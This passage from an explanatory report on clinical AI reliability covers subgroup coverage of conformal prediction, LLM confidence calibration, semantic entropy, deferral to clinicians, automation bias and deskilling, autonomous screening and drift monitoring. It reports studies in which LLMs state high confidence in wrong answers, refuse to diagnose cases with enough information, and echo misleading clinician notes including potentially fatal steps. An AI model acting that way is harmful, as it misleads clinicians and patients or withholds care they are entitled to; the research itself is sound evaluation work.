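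The 90% is an average over patients. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 92% of patients in nine-tenths of the population and for 72% in the remaining tenth, the average is still 90%:

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 82.8% + 7.2% = 90%.

A patient in the smaller group has a 28% chance that her set omits the true diagnosis, and the overall figure does not show this. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found the same problem in a model that distinguished seven skin conditions. The sets met the target overall, but they included the right answer more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma, which can be fatal.

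The same happened in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which examined predictions about the course of Alzheimer's disease. Overall coverage (the share of patients whose true result lay within the predicted range) met its target, but coverage was too low for high-risk groups, including carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. The shortfall for carriers was even larger in a second dataset.

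Developers can set a separate cut-off for each group, but these cut-offs are unreliable for small groups. With 19 calibration cases, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, so it depends on one or two unusual patients. About 1 in 20 such cut-offs would cover less than 77% of new patients. The fix proposed in the Alzheimer's study brought most high-risk groups up to the target but failed for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing which sensitive group a patient belongs to, and tests it on hospital records.

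A change in the mix of patients can also push average coverage below its target. If the hard-to-diagnose tenth in the example grew to half of all patients, coverage would fall to 82% even though the disease and the model had stayed the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this kind of change in mix as one of the most common ways new data differ from old.

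Changing hospitals can also reduce coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated a model on tissue images from three clinics, and its coverage fell below the target at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. In the COVID-19 case study, coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on data like the training data, but from 12% to 100% on later test data. Continually adjusting the cut-off restored average coverage but made the prediction sets much less informative.

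Sets also say little when there are only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways to reach 90% coverage when every tissue sample is either benign or malignant:

| | Correct single answer | Both answers | Wrong single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second system | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Both systems meet the coverage guarantee, but every single-diagnosis set from the second system is wrong. Some published studies treat single-diagnosis sets as safe to act on, but conformal prediction does not guarantee that they are.

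### Asking a language model how sure it is

An LLM can simply state its confidence. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties to each of six models and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives their accuracy and their calibration error, which here compares stated confidence with the share of right answers:

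| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the second worst calibrated. Error also varied by specialty, averaging 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

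Users may be unable to spot a model's wrong answers even when its calibration error is small. If a model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, it has no calibration error, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, matters more for judging a single output, and older models did poorly on it. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models in 2024 on 2,522 questions from American licensing exams. The AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51, which is no better than chance, to 0.70.

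Confident errors were also common in other tests. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o stated high confidence in 67 of its 71 wrong answers and Gemini 2.0 Pro in 30 of 32. Both models expressed almost as much confidence in wrong answers as in right ones. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence, with rates from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

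Bentegeac and colleagues found a better signal in the probabilities that an LLM calculates as it writes. An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as a measure of confidence. The AUROC of this measure ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. For GPT-4o, answers above the best threshold were right 98% of the time and those below it 66%. The researchers chose each threshold using the same questions they tested it on, so the gap would probably be a little smaller on new questions.

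These probabilities are harder to use outside an exam. Some developers don't release them, which is why Bentegeac and colleagues could not test Claude or Gemini. In free text, a model may also put nearly all its probability on one diagnosis but split it between different wordings, such as "pulmonary embolism" and "a clot in the lung".

### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Another option is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues took further in 2024, does this by meaning instead of wording, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains. The software collects perhaps ten answers and uses a second language model to check whether each pair of answers implies the other. Answers that do so go into the same group. In its simplest form, semantic entropy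 is then

H = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Full versions also weight each answer by its probability. For ten answers about a breathless patient, the simple form gives:

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten mean a clot in the lung, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Six mean a clot, three pneumonia, one heart failure | 0.90 |
| Ten different diagnoses | 2.30 |

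If the software compared wordings, the first row would also score 2.30, although the model never changed its diagnosis.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared measures of uncertainty on clinical questions and found semantic entropy the strongest overall, even for small models. However, semantic entropy requires several answers to each question. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) used ten, which take ten times as much computation to generate as one answer and can require a second model to make up to 90 comparisons of meaning. If that model fails to recognise that two answers mean the same, the uncertainty estimate will be too high.

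Clinical summaries are even harder to judge because the text already exists and there are no alternative answers to compare. *Reverse Probing* (2026) asked an LLM to explain each sentence of a summary ten times and measured how much the explanations differed. Semantic entropy did better than two other methods in some of these tests and worse in others.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as designed for confabulation, in which a model lacks the knowledge to answer and produces something different on each attempt. If a model has learned an outdated dose, it may give that dose ten times out of ten, and the entropy will be zero. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found this pattern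 in o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models, whose repeated answers agreed far more often than their low accuracy justified. *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes using the probabilities of the answers when they all share one meaning. This may reveal some uncertainty that the entropy misses, but not an error to which the model assigns high probability.

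A clinician can therefore treat disagreement as a good reason to check an answer, but agreement as only weak evidence that it is right.

### Deferral and the error curve

A system that measures its uncertainty can use it for deferral, answering the cases it is sure of and passing the rest to a person. To judge how well this works, testers rank the cases by confidence and plot the error rate among the answered cases against the share of cases answered. In the breast cancer data from *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning*, four points on that curve were:

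| Share of cases answered | Error rate among them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.3% |
| 70% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 6.1% |
| 30% | 3.8% |

If the system deferred cases at random, the error rate would stay at about 21% however many it deferred. A steep fall shows that the confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones. A hospital can use the curve to find the highest share of cases it could automate at an error rate it accepts, but it should confirm that error rate on new cases.

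The curve can hide which errors remain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when the model answered only the quarter of cases it was most confident about. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. Sensitivity in that quarter was 61.1%, so the model missed nearly four in ten of the abnormal cases it answered. Testers should therefore plot missed disease and false alarms separately.

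Deferred cases may also be hard for people. When the liver tumour study set aside the least certain 30% of cases, two-thirds of the tumours in them were smaller than 5 mL. Deferral helps only if the person who takes over does better on those cases than the software would have. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding an answer led clinicians to miss more diagnoses.

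### CoDoC

CoDoC, an early deferral system from Google, is a small add-on to an existing image reader that takes the clinician's accuracy into account. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023. CoDoC needs the image reader's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case, according to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*.

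CoDoC uses these to estimate whether the software or radiologists are more often right at each score. If the software was right on 70% of past mammograms with a score near 0.4 and radiologists were right on 85%, CoDoC would pass a new mammogram with that score to a radiologist. The software usually does at least as well as radiologists when the score is very low or very high, so CoDoC accepts its answer in those cases. The hospital can also choose how to balance missed cancers against false alarms.

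In a test on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers, and cut the radiologists' workload by 66%. It also referred mammograms to radiologists more often for women over 70, for whom the AI software was less accurate than the radiologists, even though CoDoC did not have the women's ages. For this group, CoDoC made up much of the gap in accuracy but did not beat the radiologists.

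For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial programs that read chest X-rays. To test whether any rule using the score could have helped the other two, the researchers trained a more flexible version on the test cases. Even then, it barely improved on the software alone. Those two programs were already much better than the radiologists, so deferring to the radiologists had little to gain. A hospital can run this check before buying a deferral system.

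All these results came from old records. The radiologists had read the images in their normal work, without knowing that software would later pass them only the difficult ones. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical".

In a later preprint, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) add a third option. Their system can answer alone, defer to a person, or defer and show the person its advice. It did better than people alone, AI alone, or people who always had AI advice. They claim the study is the first on real medical images with human readings, but CoDoC had already used such readings.

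### Prospective evidence from mammography

A prospective trial has since tested a simpler form of deferral, in which software classes low-risk mammograms as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain, and her colleagues enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut National du Cancer, every woman's mammogram went through both this strategy and standard reading by two radiologists, in parallel. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%.

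The table combines recall rates from AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* with cancer counts worked out from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*:

| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women called back for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

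The extra cancers were probably found because radiologists had AI support for the mammograms they did read, since leaving the others unread could not have found any. The AI strategy also missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, including 11 that no radiologist saw because the software had classed them as low-risk. Nine of these 11 were in examinations by tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, which suggests testing the threshold separately for each type of examination.

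The researchers knew about those 11 cancers only because two radiologists also read every mammogram. A clinic that stopped reading low-risk mammograms would find such cancers only when a woman developed symptoms or returned for screening. These figures do not include cancers that both strategies missed.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives a second estimate of what automatic dismissal might miss. The software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations as normal, but radiologists could still investigate them and found cancer in 45, or about one in 5,800. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what else radiologists could do with the time saved. In their review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude that AI triage consistently halves radiologists' workload without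 compromising detection. But their conclusion also covers triage that leaves no mammogram unread, as in MASAI, where at least one radiologist read every one.

### When a language model should not answer

Deferral by LLMs is much less developed. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave models psychiatric cases, some of which experts had judged to contain too little information for a diagnosis. Although the models were explicitly allowed to abstain, most diagnosed more than 60% of those cases, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B abstained more often, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. Telling a model that it may abstain therefore tends to replace unsupported diagnoses with unnecessary abstentions.

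A model that lacks information can also ask for it, which is better than abstaining. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) scores answering, asking and deferring separately, but only on synthetic cases. No clinically validated standard exists for when a model should defer, so the researchers counted every deferral as a non-decision, neither right nor wrong. A hospital could build such a standard by having clinicians review its past cases and mark the ones a model should defer on, before they see any model output.

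## Deciding when a human must check, and making the check work

If a system refers only its low-confidence outputs to a person, nobody checks the confident ones, and some of those are wrong. Having a person check every output takes time away from patients, and reviewers still miss many errors. A hospital therefore has to decide which outputs a person must check before anyone acts on them.

### A rule for when review pays

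Review pays when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, L is the loss that a correction avoids, and c is the cost of the review. L and c must be in the same unit, such as money.

Suppose an LLM drafts replies to patients' messages, and a nurse reads each draft before it goes out. Some drafts explain how to prepare for a blood test, where an error means a repeat visit. Others state a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, where an error can cause a stroke or a serious bleed.

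| | Blood test instructions | Warfarin dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the nurse corrects it (d) | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss from an error (L) | $100 | $20,000 |
| Expected saving per review (p × d × L) | $1 | $200 |
| Cost of the review (c) | $3 | $3 |

Review pays for the warfarin doses but not for the blood test instructions. The break-even loss is c/(p × d), or $300.

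The rule so far assumes that reviewers only remove errors, but they also change outputs that were correct. If o is the chance that a reviewer wrongly overrides a correct output and H is the harm this does, review pays when

p × d × L − (1 − p) × o × H > c.

Changing a correct warfarin dose to a wrong one does as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, so H is also $20,000. Correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small o causes a lot of harm. If the nurse changes 2% of the correct doses to wrong ones, each review prevents $200 of harm on average and causes $392. Her review prevents more harm than it causes only if she keeps that rate below about 1%.

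Guessing d is dangerous even when the rule gives the right answer. Suppose the hospital assumes that the nurse corrects 90% of wrong doses. It then expects 0.2% of doses to be wrong after review, or one in 500. If she really corrects 20%, the figure is 1.6%, or one in 63. Review would still be worth paying for, saving $80 for every $3 spent, so the rule would not reveal the mistake. But the hospital would have eight times as many wrong doses as it expected when it approved the system. It therefore also has to check whether the error rate after review, p × (1 − d), is low enough. When errors cost less, a wrong guess can change the rule's answer. If an error costs $500, review saves $9 per dose when d is 90% but only $2 when d is 20%, which is less than the $3 it costs.

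### How often reviewers correct the AI's errors

In a well-known experiment, most radiologists failed to correct most of the errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI system. The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

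| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a direct estimate of d. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, corrected fewer than half of the errors. These figures may not apply in a clinic. Readers should be more suspicious of a system that is wrong in 30% of cases than of a real one, but they may also take less care when no patient depends on the answer. Also, a wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a missed cancer.

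Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, in which nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. With so few readers, one or two unusually careful ones could account for the difference.

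Both experiments concern suggestions the AI got wrong. Findings it misses can be worse, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look again. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI while researchers tracked their eye movements. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at those cases when using AI. Because the AI can lower d, a hospital can't estimate d from how well its staff work unaided. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

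Language models can mislead doctors in the same way, including doctors who have learned about the models' weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, names the model as ChatGPT-4o. One group saw its normal advice on six written cases, while the other saw advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six. The second group diagnosed less accurately, even though consulting the model was optional. The training wasn't enough to stop the errors from misleading doctors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken the course.

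Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. How hard the advice is to check may matter more than its apparent source. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as independent checking becomes more difficult. It also cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

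In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had an LLM's assessment of the patient with the notes of physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart. This result is somewhat reassuring, and the researchers take it as evidence that physicians did not simply copy the assessment. But the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the assessment, and the comparison does not show what physicians did when the assessment was wrong.

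For some errors, d is close to zero however careful the reviewer is. Sánchez describes an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care using past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. A doctor looking at one score would have had no reason to question it. Researchers found the bias only by comparing 49,618 patients. In their simulation, measuring illness directly raised the proportion of Black patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

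### When people make good outputs worse

The evidence on o is less direct, because most studies ask physicians to write their own answers with an AI's help, not to approve or change a finished one. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently left out or rejected much of what the model would have got right, but the trial did not record why.

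In a much larger study with a similar result, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 Chinese physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. Their plans scored 53.4 out of 100 without help and 66.3 with an AI tool, but the tool's own plans scored about 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it. Some of the researchers work for a medical technology company that took part in the study. The score measures how many of an expert panel's requirements a plan mentions, so physicians lost points if they considered a requirement but didn't write it down.

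Some doctors conclude that human review will soon do more harm than good for many tasks. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues, who cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person worsened results when the AI was better. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

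This is a serious argument against assuming that review can only help, but nearly all the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Averages can also hide rare severe errors, so a doctor who slightly lowers the average quality of 1,000 treatment plans but stops one fatal dose may still be worth employing. A hospital should measure both d and o before deciding, since underuse also happens with real patients, as it did when officers in Kenya left so much of AI Consult's sound advice unused.

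### Whether the clinician or the AI should go first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may anchor on it, starting from that answer and adjusting too little. The obvious remedy is for her to answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 American physicians and a customised GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Afterwards, the software could show a summary of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

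| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% to 90%, depending on the calculation |

The gap of about three points between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten. However, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

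That result doesn't show that AI should go first in a clinic. The model did well on these cases and the researchers added no errors, so physicians who relied on it heavily were getting good advice. An experiment with wrong advice, like the one by Dratsch and colleagues, could have favoured the other order. Even here, the AI did some harm. Among physicians who went first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw its answer, though they rose in 52. Part of the improvement may have come from looking at the case twice.

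Having the physician go first also had a drawback, because the model was then more likely to repeat her diagnoses. The researchers had tried to prevent this by telling the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the physicians pasted their answers into the conversation along with the case. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If a physician takes such agreement as confirmation, she may only be relying on a repetition of her own opinion.

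*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) then tested this on 61 published cases with 21 configurations of eight models. Each model received the case alone, with notes simulating an expert's reasoning, or with misleading notes that left out the correct diagnosis. Expert notes raised the rate at which models included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points. The gain is partly copying, because the expert notes listed the correct diagnosis.

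Misleading notes lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points but barely affected Gemini 3 Pro's. The notes also recommended harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the recommendations that could have led to a patient's death, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. More reasoning made GPT-5 more resistant to misleading notes, but this was not true of every model family.

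Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. Running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average. Telling the model that the clinician is unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models they tested while keeping the benefit of good notes.

A simpler approach is to keep the clinician's and the model's opinions apart until both are complete. The clinician records her view, the software sends the model only the facts of the case, and then both answers appear side by side. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, offers some support for this. It found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. But recording an opinion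 first takes time, and for a routine draft that would cancel most of the benefit of having the draft.

### Whether using AI erodes clinicians' skill

A reviewer who always works with AI may become worse at working without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible adenomas on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

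The study can't establish that AI destroys skill, although many people read it as proof. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who never got the software. The patients examined without the software, the season or the workload may also have differed between the two periods, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

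Even a real fall in adenoma detection need not mean that endoscopists have lost skill. Those used to seeing a mark on the screen may search less carefully without it, yet still recognise an adenoma when they look straight at one. Showing them recorded videos could help distinguish less careful searching from lost skill, because someone else has already done the searching. A reminder might correct a lapse in attention within days, while lost skill would take retraining.

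Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a better design. Researchers would randomly choose when each clinician starts and stops using the tool, and some would use it always or never. They could then separate several effects:

- The immediate effect is the change when a clinician uses the tool for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the further change once she is used to it.
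- The skilling effect compares a clinician who has just lost the tool with one who never had it.

The overall effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If a tool raises accuracy by six points at first but clinicians then become careless and lose four, the lasting gain is two points, and a short trial would overstate it threefold. The Polish study tried to measure the skilling effect, and comparing clinicians at the same point in time would rule out the season as an explanation. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 took changes in users' behaviour into account.

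Nobody yet knows whether the decline in the Polish study lasts or whether it happens in other specialties. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured how well physicians diagnosed without AI after they had used it. The search accepted only peer-reviewed research, so it would have missed preprints.

A hospital that always has the software may still detect adenomas in more patients. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But only the endoscopist can catch what the software misses, so if her unaided detection falls, d falls too.

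### Five ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first | The clinician records her judgement, then sees the AI's | It takes longer, and she may dismiss good advice |
| AI first | The clinician starts from the AI's answer and corrects it | She may anchor on a wrong answer |
| AI as second reader | The clinician and the AI judge separately, and another clinician settles disagreements | Nobody notices an error that both make |
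| AI sorting cases | The AI decides which cases get the most or the fastest attention | A serious case that it ranks low may wait or get less scrutiny |
| Autonomous action | The AI acts alone within set limits | Nobody sees an individual error before it takes effect |

AI can safely go first when the clinician can check its work directly, as with the outline of an organ on a scan. Checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it, so the clinician should form their own view first. AI is well suited to being a separate second reader in screening, where many programmes already pay for two readings of each image.

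AI sorting of cases does the least harm when it changes only the order in which people see them. In four American stroke centres, software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the treatment team, while doctors still read every scan. Sánchez reports that patients who had the clot removed were treated about 11 minutes sooner, but the trial was too small to show whether they recovered better. In the MASAI trial, sorting also changed how many people read each scan, with most mammograms read by one person instead of two.

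### Autonomous action within limits

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, is the best-established use of autonomous AI. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software outputs either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to repeat the screening in a year. The main trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

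Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients have retinopathy that needs referral. The software would refer 87 of these 100 and miss 13. It would also refer 84 of the other 900. A specialist examines everyone it refers and catches the false alarms, but nobody checks the 829 patients it clears. The safeguards for them are the narrow intended use, rejection of poor photographs and another screening a year later. These safeguards work because retinopathy usually develops slowly, which keeps L low for a single missed case. The same error rate would be indefensible in software that sent people with chest pain home. The software is still on the market, now as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since authorised competitors.

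In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The plan covered about 190 common drugs for patients who already had a prescription, and excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software renewed prescriptions in that class on its own.

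Limiting the pilot to renewals is sensible because a doctor has already chosen the drug. The initial review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because, by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 1.2%. Dangerous cases, such as a patient whose kidneys have started to fail since her last blood test, are also likely to be rare, and 250 renewals may include none of them. A stronger test would add cases that the software should refuse and count how often it does.

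Few other uses of AI are ready to go unsupervised. epocrates says that regulation and liability rules still assume a supervising clinician, and that payment systems have no category for care without one. The payment claim holds for most tasks, but American doctors have had a billing code for autonomous retinal screening since 2021.

### What a reviewer needs

A legal duty of oversight achieves little if reviewers can't do the job, and the first thing they need is time. Reviewing 200 drafts a day at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours. If a hospital adds this to a full clinic, reviewers will sign drafts without checking them. The hospital should include review time in c from the start. If it doesn't have time to review everything properly, it should review fewer outputs, choosing those where an error is likely or would have serious consequences.

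She also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. One physician in the trial by Everett and colleagues noticed that the model had wrongly reported a fever. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual cut-off, and the physician could catch the mistake because she had the original case in front of her. Software should therefore show the source, such as the scan, laboratory result or recording of the visit, beside the output. RSNA reports that Dratsch also suggests showing how confident the system is and teaching users how it reasons. Both are reasonable, but neither confidence figures nor explanations reliably expose wrong advice.

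An override button alone does not give a doctor real authority to reject an output. If she has to write a paragraph to reject an output but can accept it with one click, she will accept more outputs. She may also fear blame for following a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one. This fear now has some basis in England, where the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that Sánchez cites. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and "the system said so" does not count as a reason. Requiring a short note for either choice would remove the incentive to accept just to save effort. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of the acute-care staff surveyed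 agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk.

Finally, a reviewer needs to learn which errors she missed. In ordinary work she rarely finds out, because a patient harmed by a wrong dose may turn up at another hospital weeks later. A hospital can give her faster feedback by adding test cases with known errors to her practice sessions, along with correct outputs to see how many she wrongly changes. The same sessions measure d and o, but precise estimates require a fair number of cases. If reviewers correct 12 of 20 planted errors, d could be from about 39% to 78%, while 120 of 200 narrows the range to about 53% to 67%. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, because a reviewer who spots a tenfold overdose every time may still miss a plausible dose of the wrong drug.

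## Monitoring after deployment

After a hospital tests its AI system and reviewers, their performance can change even if the software stays the same. A new clinic may send older patients, a new scanner may produce sharper images, coders may start using a different code for the same diagnosis, and doctors may start giving a drug earlier. Drift is any such change in patients, data or practice that alters a system's performance.

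In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied intensive care records from a Boston hospital that changed its record-keeping system in 2008. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. After the change, one model's AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.29, which would take a model from 0.80 to 0.51, almost chance. The new system stored many of the same measurements under new labels, so the model could no longer find them. When the researchers grouped the labels by clinical meaning, so that heart rate was the same input in both systems, the AUROC fell by only 0.06.

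The Boston model failed because the records changed, even though the model itself did not. This counts against exempting locked models, which do not change by themselves, from monitoring after release. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, argues that such models may not need it, according to MedTech Dive.

### What to track

Some warning signs appear on the day something goes wrong, and others take years. For a sepsis alert, a hospital might track these:

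| What to track | Example of a warning sign | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Twice as many patients have no blood count | The same day |
| Outputs | Alerts jump from 50 to 90 a week | Within days |
| Overrides | Nurses dismiss 70% of alerts, up from 40% | Within weeks |
| Outcomes | Fewer of the flagged patients turn out to have sepsis | After weeks or months |
| Subgroup results | The alert misses more cases in younger patients | After months or years |

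Changes in inputs and outputs give the earliest warning but do not show whether the outputs are wrong. A rise in overrides may mean that the alerts have got worse or that staff are tired of them, and a fall may mean better alerts or more automation bias. Someone has to read a sample of the accepted and dismissed alerts to find out which. Staff also need an easy way to report odd outputs. In 2025 the FDA sought advice on user feedback, among other topics, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

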